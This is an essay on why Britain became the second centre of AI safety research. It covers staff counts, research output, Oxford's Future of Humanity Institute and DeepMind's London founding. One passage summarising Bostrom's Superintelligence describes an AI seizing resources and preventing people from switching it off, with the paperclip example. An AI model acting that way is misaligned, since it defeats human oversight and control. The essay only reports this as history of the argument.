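# Why Britain became the second centre of AI safety research

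## What Britain's second place consists of, and how to test an explanation of it

AI safety research is work on preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The technical work includes alignment (making a system act on the values of the people or institutions it serves), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a trained model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). The rest is on governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules under which people build and release these systems. The field's first centre was the San Francisco Bay Area, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and a cluster of non-profit groups in Berkeley. Britain is the second centre, and most of its researchers work in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

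People commonly give five explanations for Britain's second place. Moral philosophers at Oxford treated human extinction as a serious subject before most other academics did. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, started in London. Wealthy donors chose to fund British groups. Researchers in Britain shared a language with their colleagues in Berkeley, and often had friends there. And in 2023 the British government began putting public money into the subject. All five could be true, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed, and the answer depends on what exactly needs explaining.

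### What counts as AI safety research

Definitions differ mainly in how bad a harm has to be to count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) is about risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". A lower standard of severe or catastrophic harm also includes a crippling cyberattack or a poison made with a chatbot's help. That standard is closer to the daily work of the largest British employer in the field, the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff study cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

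Some outsiders object to how AI safety is defined. Crooked Timber (2023), a group blog by academics, complained that the definition behind the British government's summit of November 2023 left out harms that had already happened, such as errors that cost people their state benefits and mistranslations that cost refugees their asylum claims. The post placed the harms the summit did focus on "hundreds of years from now", which is inaccurate for the government's AI safety institute, since it tests current chatbots for instructions on making anthrax. But the definition does affect measurement, because a count that includes research on bias and fairness can rank countries differently from one that leaves it out.

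There is rough agreement on which organisations belong at the core. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the safety literature with other work on responsible AI, drew papers from a list of 35 safety labs. The list includes AISI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as well as Anthropic and the Berkeley groups. A centre also needs researchers, employers, funders and training programmes close enough to hire from and learn from one another. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online essay that argues for spreading AI safety work out, places most of the field's talent in five cities, two of them British: San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. The essay also describes the British and Bay Area movements as having distinct identities and priorities, so the British movement is more than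 an extension of the Bay Area's.

### Counting people

The most useful headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement, organised largely from Oxford, that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort and money do the most good. LessWrong is the main site of the rationalist community, a network centred on Berkeley that discussed AI risk early. The analysis lists organisations with their founding years and estimated staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). It estimates about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in its 2022 predecessor.

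The lists do not sort organisations by country. Picking out those with their main base in Britain gives the following.

| Organisation | Founded | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2023 | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 10 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | |
| Conjecture | 2022 | 10 | |
| London Initiative for Safe AI and related programmes | 2023 | 10 | |
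| GovAI | 2018 | | 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | | 25 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | | 15 |
| ControlAI | 2023 | | 10 |
| Forethought | 2018 | | 8 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2019 | | 5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | | 5 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | | 3 |
| **Britain** | | **119** | **146** |
| **World** | | **604** | **489** |
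| **British share** | | **20%** | **30%** |

Across both columns, Britain has 265 of 1,093 FTEs, a little under a quarter. No other country except the United States comes close. The Chinese organisations in the two lists have 45 FTEs in total. LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation in Montreal, has 10, and the French groups SaferAI and CeSIA have 19 between them. The European AI Office has 50, but it belongs to the European Union as a whole.

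The British total is also spread unevenly across research areas. The analysis files three organisations under evaluations, and 69 of their 100 FTEs are at AISI and Apollo Research, a London non-profit. It files none of the five British technical organisations under interpretability, although DeepMind has an interpretability team, which the list puts in a miscellaneous category. Three quarters of Britain's technical FTEs are at organisations that opened in 2022 or later, while three quarters of its non-technical FTEs are at organisations that opened in 2019 or earlier. Britain had a base in governance and general thinking about risk well before most of its technical employers existed, so one explanation may not fit both halves of the table equally well.

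A stricter or looser count would change the figures somewhat. The technical list also includes a Cambridge group under David Krueger, with 15 FTEs, and one FTE at ARIA, a British government research funder. Including these raises the British technical share to 22 per cent. Without AISI the share falls to 12 per cent, though some of AISI's staff would presumably be doing similar work elsewhere in the country if the institute did not exist.

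*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* drew its list of organisations from web searches and an AI research tool. Its author then looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and estimated staff numbers by what the author called an intuitive guess. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that this measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and so misses academics who work on AI safety but do not use the label. The researcher also put the Berkeley centre's own technical staff at 18, where the list has 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. On LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that revisions of the historical figures had consistently gone upward, and inferred that the present total is too low by 50 to 100 per cent. Another found Apart Research listed twice, an error the author promised to correct.

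The known errors in the count are uneven across countries, and correcting them could raise or lower the British share. One commenter believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A member of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs were relevant to risks from the most advanced AI, which would reduce the British non-technical share to 27 per cent. The same person asked why the non-technical list included DeepMind but not its American rivals. It now includes OpenAI but still not Anthropic. The sums above also assign each organisation to one country, although some have staff in several. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has staff in California, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*, and American companies have researchers in London.

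None of this seriously threatens Britain's lead over Canada, Germany or France unless the list is missing a great many academics. For example, it has no entry for Mila, the large AI institute in Montreal. China is harder to judge, because Britain would drop to third if the analysis has missed about 220 Chinese FTEs, and nobody in the discussion estimated how many it missed.

The evidence from 2026 is partial. The AI Security Institute now puts its technical staff at over 100, double the figure in the list, whereas The New York Times gives it roughly 100 employees of all kinds. Changing only AISI's count to 100 technical FTEs would raise the British share to 26 per cent, but other organisations have grown too. The effect of American companies' new offices is even harder to judge. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports that OpenAI has chosen London for its largest research hub outside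 San Francisco. Anthropic has taken space for 800 people at King's Cross, and 150sec puts its existing London staff at over 200, but neither figure separates safety researchers from engineers and salespeople. The total number of people working on AI safety is still small by the industry's standards. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

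### Counting papers

Britain ranks fourth rather than second in data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO counts English-language articles on AI safety by the country of their authors' organisations. For 2019 to 2024, it lists 11,829 articles for the United States, 6,772 for China, 2,588 for Germany, 2,471 for Britain, 1,486 for Canada and 1,159 for France. Britain ranks third for highly cited articles, with 313 to China's 916 and Germany's 264.

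The order of Britain and Germany is uncertain. A machine-learning model selects the articles, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that the model produces false positives and that all the numbers are estimates. In that earlier edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, Britain was ahead of Germany.

China's lead is too large for such errors to explain, and results from ETO's broad definition of AI safety. ETO says it tried to capture "everything in the ballpark". *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (the corruption of a model through its training data) among its notable clusters. Much of this is ordinary university computer science, and countries with large computer science departments produce a lot of it. The ten most productive organisations include the Technical University of Munich but no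 British institution. The ten most productive companies include no British firm either, while the German engineering group Bosch is eighth with 93 articles. DeepMind is either counted as part of its American owner or falls outside the top ten.

Britain's rank also varies in counts of research on related subjects. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 American papers, 79 British, and 60 each from China and Germany, which puts Britain second. Counting authors instead of papers puts China second, with 241 to Britain's 183. In research on AI governance, *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) ranked Britain third overall, behind the United States and China.

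The headcount involves guesswork, but it is a better measure than published papers for explaining why Britain became a centre. It tries to include only people who work on severe and catastrophic risks, and it counts jobs, which draw people to a place. Counting papers also misses a lot of British work, because AISI shares much of its research only with companies and government agencies. Britain is second specifically in the number of people at organisations dedicated to AI safety, and is third or fourth in published research on AI safety in the broad sense.

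The affiliations of the 33 writers listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also agree with the headcount. Eleven are at British organisations, eleven at American ones, and two each at Canadian, German and French ones. The sample is biased, however, because the British government published the previous edition and its contacts may well have influenced who was on the team.

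### The order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates matter. Most are firm, but founding years can differ by a year or more depending on what writers count as the founding. The founding year of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for instance, is 2012 in the field count and 2013 in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an online history with a database of 323 events. GovAI opened inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Anderljung, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) still gave FHI as their address in April 2021.

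| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2010 | DeepMind starts in London |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk starts at Cambridge |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | GovAI opens within FHI |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford University and becomes independent |
| 2023 | Apollo Research and the London Initiative for Safe AI open; the government hosts the Bletchley Park summit and creates AISI |
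| 2024 | FHI closes |
| 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce large expansions in London |

### Testing the explanations

A necessary condition is a cause without which the outcome would not have happened. A sufficient condition is a cause that would have produced the outcome by itself. Comparing countries tests both. One country that has the cause but lacks the outcome is enough to show that the cause is not sufficient. For example, if Canada had a leading AI laboratory but no large safety community, then a leading laboratory is not sufficient.

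It is harder to disprove that a cause was necessary. A place that has the outcome without the cause shows that other places can do without it, but not that Britain could have. The Bay Area grew a safety community with no equivalent of Oxford's philosophy faculty at its centre, but it had other things that Britain lacked, and perhaps Britain could only have developed one through Oxford. Testing that possibility requires a counterfactual, a reasoned claim about what would have happened in Britain had one fact been different. Nobody can rerun the events to check such a claim, but it can be better or worse supported, for example by evidence that a founder had a firm offer in another city or that a second donor was ready to pay.

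Most explanations for Britain's position will probably fail both tests when applied strictly, but it would be a mistake to reject them for that reason. The philosopher J. L. Mackie addressed this problem in his 1965 article *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, because a fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The three conditions were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

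In symbols, let *P* be the outcome, *A* the cause in question, *X* the rest of its bundle, and *Y* all the other bundles that would also have produced *P*. Then

*P* occurs if and only if (*A* and *X*) or *Y*,

where neither *A* alone nor *X* alone is enough for *P*. To say that *A* caused *P* on a particular occasion, Mackie required in addition that *A* and *X* were both present and that no bundle without *A* was complete. The last requirement is the demanding one here. Suppose that *A* is DeepMind's presence in London and *X* is the supply of donors, philosophers and willing officials. If Britain had also assembled a second bundle that would have produced the same centre without DeepMind, then DeepMind does not pass, however much it contributed in practice. An explanation therefore has to say what else was in the bundle, and whether a substitute was at hand.

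Britain's rank depends on how many safety researchers other countries have, as well as on its own number. If Montreal had built up 300 of them, Britain would be third with the same people it has now. An explanation therefore has to cover both why Britain has a few hundred people in this field and why no country other than the United States has more. A cause may matter for only one of these. For example, the reasons that the field stayed small in France could have nothing to do with Oxford.

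There is little evidence for tests of this kind. Five causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there are only five relevant countries to compare (Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany and France), so many different combinations of causes will fit the evidence. The countries are also not independent, since the same donors and researchers operate in several of them and a success in one place can draw people away from another. Path dependence, where early and possibly accidental events fix the result, would make it even harder to infer a general rule.

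Participants also wrote most of the record. Burden and colleagues work in the field whose history they tell. The field count appeared on the field's own forums, with data from Ryan Kidd, who co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, one of the organisations counted. Even when writing in good faith, people inside a movement tend to remember its founders and arguments better than the visa rules, rents and salaries that also decided where people worked. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* criticises a "too tidy" story in which a few philosophers raise the alarm and the researchers follow. Its own database has 9 events for 2005 to 2013 and at least 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, partly because recent events were easier to collect. The early years, when one person's choice of city could have mattered most, have the fewest documents. For that period, dates, grants and staff lists are more reliable than founders'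 later accounts of their motives.

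## The case for Oxford moral philosophy

The oldest of the five explanations starts with moral philosophers at Oxford, who argued that people who do not yet exist matter morally, and that human extinction would therefore be far worse than a disaster with survivors. Two younger philosophers there, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started the effective altruism movement. Nick Bostrom applied the same kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence and ran an institute that could employ people who found it convincing. On this account, Britain had people who wanted to work on AI risk well before it had many jobs for them.

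### Why extinction, and why AI

Derek Parfit spent nearly all his working life at All Souls College, Oxford. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, ranks him among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to consider three possible futures:

1. the world stays at peace;
2. nuclear war leaves one person in a hundred alive;
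3. nuclear war leaves nobody alive.

Parfit thought most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. He believed the second difference is much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war that left no survivors could prevent most of human history.

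Utilitarians can accept this because so much happiness would be lost. Parfit pointed out that people who care little about total happiness can accept it too, if they value science, art and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these probably lie ahead. Other philosophers were thinking along similar lines. McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, suggested that neglect of future generations was perhaps the most important flaw in the usual "better red than dead" debate.

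In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quoted Parfit's passage and put numbers on it. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years. Lowering the probability of extinction by Δ*p* is then worth

Δ*p* × 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. He concluded that people acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he called "maxipok". He named machine intelligence among the technologies that seemed to carry significant risk.

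By the same calculation, AI can be a priority even for somebody who thinks disaster unlikely. Suppose the chance of AI destroying humanity is one in a thousand, and a research programme would remove a hundredth of that chance. Then Δ*p* is 10⁻⁵, and the programme saves 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now alive. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it saves 80,000, which is still a lot, but a good health programme might match it.

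All of this is open to dispute. People who are never born are not worse off for it, and some philosophers hold that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. Parfit was still working on that view in an unfinished essay he submitted on 1 January 2017, shortly before his death. His comparison also assumes that the surviving one per cent would recover. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes economic models in which they would not. In these models, fertility depends on the ratio of capital to labour, so a disaster that destroys both in the same proportion leaves the population permanently smaller, and preventing such disasters is as valuable as preventing extinction.

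Another objection is that humanity may not have a billion years even if it survives this century. A post on Practical Ethics, the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, uses a model in which every century has value *v* and extinction risk *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, eliminating it for this century is worth only five centuries, because a later catastrophe would probably follow before long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that ignoring this background risk is one of several errors that have inflated the estimates. MacAskill himself now rejects maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that people can also shape the far future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent.

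These objections matter a good deal for ethics but less for history, since the argument only had to persuade people. It also mattered most when AI looked weak. A one per cent chance of AI killing everybody already means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so anyone who accepts that estimate hardly needs Parfit to conclude that the problem is urgent. In the 2000s, few people thought the danger was that close. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI was unusual at the time in expecting AI to become transformative in the not-too-distant future, and in thinking that even remote possibilities deserved study.

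### From charity to careers

Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. Ord trained in computer science before turning to philosophy, and Parfit co-supervised his Oxford doctorate. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) traces Ord's commitment to giving to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin a coat to save a child drowning in front of you, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and looked for the charities that would do the most good with it. He found that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who does not compare them can easily lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

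In 2009 Ord met MacAskill, then a graduate student, and the two talked for five hours in a graveyard. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, another Oxford student, started 80,000 Hours, which applies the same comparisons to jobs. The name is a rough count of the hours in a working life.

The career advice probably did more than the pledge to help the research field grow. A student whom Parfit convinced in 1984 had nowhere to apply. Thirty years later, such a student could find an organisation that recommended work on AI risk, friends who had taken the advice, and an institute in the same city with vacancies. Ord worked at FHI, whose staff gave effective altruists many of their ideas about existential risk and learned from them to choose research topics by how much difference the work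 would make.

The movement explains the field's growth better than it explains Britain's share of it. People could follow its career advice anywhere, and many who did went to California. Oxford benefited to the extent that people stayed near the movement's headquarters or came to Britain to join them.

### How FHI turned the argument into jobs

FHI began among Oxford's practical ethicists. Bostrom had joined the philosophy faculty in 2003 on a research fellowship. Julian Savulescu, who directed the Uehiro Centre and shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research about the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, and in 2005 a small part of Martin's gift funded a few people for three years. The institute grew up inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre and kept offices in the same building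 until 2021. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of his first recruits, lodged in Parfit's house.

AI became the main subject only gradually. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk and found that the chapter on AI was taking it over. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the participants. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Further conferences followed in December 2012 and September 2013, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote at the 2013 conference.

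Bostrom published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Its argument depends mainly on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's capability and its goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine need not have decent goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain means are useful for almost any goal, and that some of these means are dangerous, such as seizing resources or preventing anyone from switching the machine off. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system that is given the task of improving a paperclip factory and ends up converting the Earth into paperclip factories. Combined with Parfit's comparison, the two claims give a reason to think that AI could end human history and to care about that more than about almost anything else.

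The book sold over 250,000 copies, according to *AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research. The case study also includes testimony from an officer of Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that became FHI's largest funder, who wrote that Bostrom's work had directly influenced the foundation's decisions. Universities write these documents to earn credit, so they select flattering evidence, but a funder's account of why it spent its own money is better evidence of influence than sales figures.

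FHI grew to about 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic. Its Research Scholars Programme, which started in 2018, gave young researchers two years at the institute, and its scholarships supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program (the university's case study gives 2018). The program became FHI's largest team, but left the university in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's administrative restrictions and continued as the independent GovAI.

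Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Dafoe went to DeepMind. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and later led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models answer truthfully. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Not all of them stayed in Britain. Leike and Evans both went to the Bay Area, the field's first centre, so FHI strengthened research there too.

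Headcounts at British organisations give a rough idea of how much of the field descends from FHI. GovAI came directly out of it. Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, employs Ord and MacAskill. The Cambridge risk centre had an FHI administrator as its first executive director. These three have 51 of the 146 British non-technical FTEs, or 35 per cent. Adding Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, which Sandberg lists among the projects that followed FHI's early work on AI, raises the figure to 52 per cent. None of the five British organisations on the technical list began as part of FHI.

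### Where the interest in AI came from

Bostrom was a transhumanist before he became an Oxford philosopher. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. In the 1990s he belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who became one of the most influential writers on AI risk, was also an Extropian and came to the subject without the support of a university.

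The dates are also evidence against Oxford as the source of the idea. In 1997, as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, Bostrom wrote a paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive. His first major paper on existential risk appeared in 2002. He was a lecturer at Yale from 2000 to 2002, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and moved to Oxford in 2003. In his early work, he worried that a catastrophe would stop humanity from reaching a transhuman future.

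Moral philosophy did give other people a reason to care, which transhumanism did not. Someone can accept Parfit's comparison without wanting to upload their mind or live for a thousand years. Bostrom's 2013 article assumes only that lives have value, that the values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. These premises are controversial but familiar in ethics, and effective altruists could adopt them directly. Most likely, transhumanism led Bostrom to superintelligence, and moral philosophy helped him recruit people who were not transhumanists.

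FHI's early record also fits the Oxford explanation poorly. Its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, with money from the European Union. By 2011 its most cited article was a survey of methods for improving memory and attention. Sandberg says that the institute, which had only three salaried researchers besides the director, sometimes had to take on less relevant work to pay the bills. His account has some support, since FHI organised a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject the same year. The enhancement work delayed its work on AI by perhaps five years, but FHI was hiring AI safety researchers a decade before most of Britain's technical organisations existed.

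### The quarrel with the philosophy faculty

The philosophy faculty was never very enthusiastic about FHI. In 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Many of the junior researchers left over the next few years. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and it closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. It wanted to hire quickly and from any discipline, but senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to arrange. Its administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took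 to access one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved.

FHI deserves part of the blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scholars' programme, resigned in August 2021, and in his resignation letter he criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him during an investigation, which concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that FHI was closed for lack of capacity to manage it, and that the email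 played no part.

Nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side. The chair of the faculty declined to comment to Ough, and the university sent only a short general statement, so the faculty's motives are uncertain. Hostility to the subject does not seem to fully explain its actions. Ough noted in an earlier article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about the future but in a more conventional academic style, was still open in the same faculty in November 2024. The University of Oxford also entered FHI's work on AI under philosophy in the 2021 assessment, claiming credit for research by an institute that could no longer hire freely.

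This seriously weakens any explanation that credits Oxford's philosophers as a body. It is less of a problem for an explanation that credits a small circle around Parfit, the Uehiro Centre and FHI, because by the time of the freeze Ord had published his existential-risk book *The Precipice*, GovAI was large enough to survive on its own, and effective altruism had its own organisations outside the university.

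### Departments that produced no centre

Princeton, Rutgers and the Australian National University all have strong ethicists, but none of them produced anything like FHI. Princeton is the hardest case for the Oxford explanation. It had plenty of money, and Singer, whose drowning child argument converted Ord, took up a chair there in 1999, but the movement that grew out of his argument started in Oxford.

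Rutgers had both the people and the argument. McMahan taught there for about a decade before moving to Oxford in 2014. Nick Beckstead wrote a doctoral dissertation there that defended almost exactly Bostrom's conclusion. In a summary, Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, reduced the matter to four questions:

| Question | Beckstead's answer |
|---|---|
| Is it important that people exist in the future? | Yes |
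| Does each further period in which humanity flourishes add less value than the one before? | No |
| Should we discount benefits because they come later? | No |
| Should we maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes? | Yes |

Beckstead argued that these answers together strongly suggest that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. After training at Rutgers, he went to work at FHI in Oxford, which would pay him to act on that conclusion.

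The comparison shows that a good ethics department is not enough, even if its members accept the argument. Bostrom alone was not enough either, since he spent two years at Yale and no institute came of it. In Mackie's terms, Oxford philosophy was only one part of a sufficient set of conditions. The others were a director already interested in AI, a donor who did not mind that the subject had no academic standing, and a neighbouring centre willing to take in the new institute. Each of the other universities lacked at least one of these three. With so few cases, it is impossible to say which condition made the difference.

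### Shelter and prestige

Even if most of these objections are right, Oxford arguably gave FHI two valuable things, often without meaning to. The first was time, since FHI's researchers did not have to teach and felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals as funding improved. Bostrom could take chances on unusual people by offering contracts of two or three years, and he extended only about 30 per cent of them. Few employers in 2005 would have let a group spend years on a danger that most AI researchers considered fanciful.

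Oxford's name was also useful. Yudkowsky had no degree, but co-writing a chapter with Bostrom for a Cambridge University Press handbook brought his ideas to an academic audience. Parliament invited eight people from FHI to speak. Staff valued the connection, which Ough reports made them reluctant to leave the university even when the freeze was badly hampering the institute. But the connection also brought constraints. In the early years, faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and some hires had to produce work those members would recognise.

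Another famous university could probably have supplied the same things. Cambridge did so from 2012, though it had an administrator from FHI to get its centre going. Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have invented the study of AI governance, but more slowly and with fewer experts. Such a delay could matter a great deal to a national ranking. When money and official interest arrived, Britain already had people who had worked on the subject for years, while countries without an FHI had to start from a much smaller base.

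The evidence therefore supports a claim about a small group at Oxford, and it is strongest for governance and for the period before about 2018. In that field and period, the links from the argument to FHI, and from FHI to today's organisations, are well documented, and no other British group was doing comparable work on the same scale. The link to technical research is weaker. FHI employed some of the first people in the world to work on alignment, but the largest British employers of technical researchers grew out of a company and a government department. Oxford contributed to them at most by persuading and training some of the people they hired.

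## The case for DeepMind

DeepMind is the most obvious explanation for the technical safety research that Oxford's influence doesn't explain well. The company has been based in London since 2010, one of its founders considered AI the greatest danger of the century, and it has employed a team to work on that danger since 2016. It is harder to estimate how much of Britain's technical safety research would exist without DeepMind.

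### Why the company was in London

The founders started DeepMind in London because they were already there. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had earned his doctorate in Lugano and held a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He met Demis Hassabis there in 2009. Hassabis was a researcher from north London who had been a chess prodigy and had designed computer games. The next year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. TIME reported in a 2023 profile of Legg that they wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and use it to solve humanity's other problems.

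Investors doubted that London was the place to build an AI company. Peter Thiel, an American investor whom the founders met through people worried about AI risk, put in about $2.25 million. Hassabis said in a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider that Thiel had never invested outside the United States before and thought nobody could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind based on more than 30 hours of conversation with Hassabis, reports that Thiel likened investing in AI in Britain to investing in Cambodia, according to the newsletter AI Book Review.

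Hassabis gave his own reasons at a London event, reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). He wanted to show that Britain could do it, and he admitted that he liked being the underdog. But his main reason was that American companies were overlooking British talent, so DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years". A few years after the founding, Suleyman credited part of the company's success to being "somewhat removed" from Silicon Valley's way of doing things (Business Insider, *DeepMind cofounder*).

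These two founders had a simpler reason to start in London: they lived there. Successful founders tend to remember their choices as more calculated than they were, but the economic argument is still sound. In 2010 a European with a doctorate in machine learning who wanted to work on general intelligence had very few possible employers, so DeepMind could hire excellent people without bidding against Silicon Valley companies for each of them.

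Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's history. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company. Google could promise enough computing power, and it agreed to let DeepMind keep some independence and stay in London. It bought the company in 2014 for about £400 million. The decision to keep the researchers in London, rather than take the obvious step of moving them to Google's base in California, was one of the main turning points in the field's history in Britain.

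DeepMind's success still owed a lot to America. The British company-data firm Beauhurst notes in its review of the book that the founders were constantly flying there, first to study and then to raise money. London had the people and the founders, but the first large investment and the computing power came from California.

### A founder who expected danger

Legg's interest in advanced AI began before Oxford's FHI existed. He told TIME that he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, and concluded that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly a mathematical study of how an ideal agent would behave in an unfamiliar environment, but it ends with the wider consequences of superintelligent machines. The Canadian branch of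 the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on AI risk, gave him a $10,000 prize.

Legg's clearest statements about the danger are from 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. In an interview on LessWrong, he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", which NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated at the time of the sale. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He probably formed some of these views before starting the company, but the written record from before 2010 shows an interest in superintelligence and its consequences more than a firm ranking of risks.

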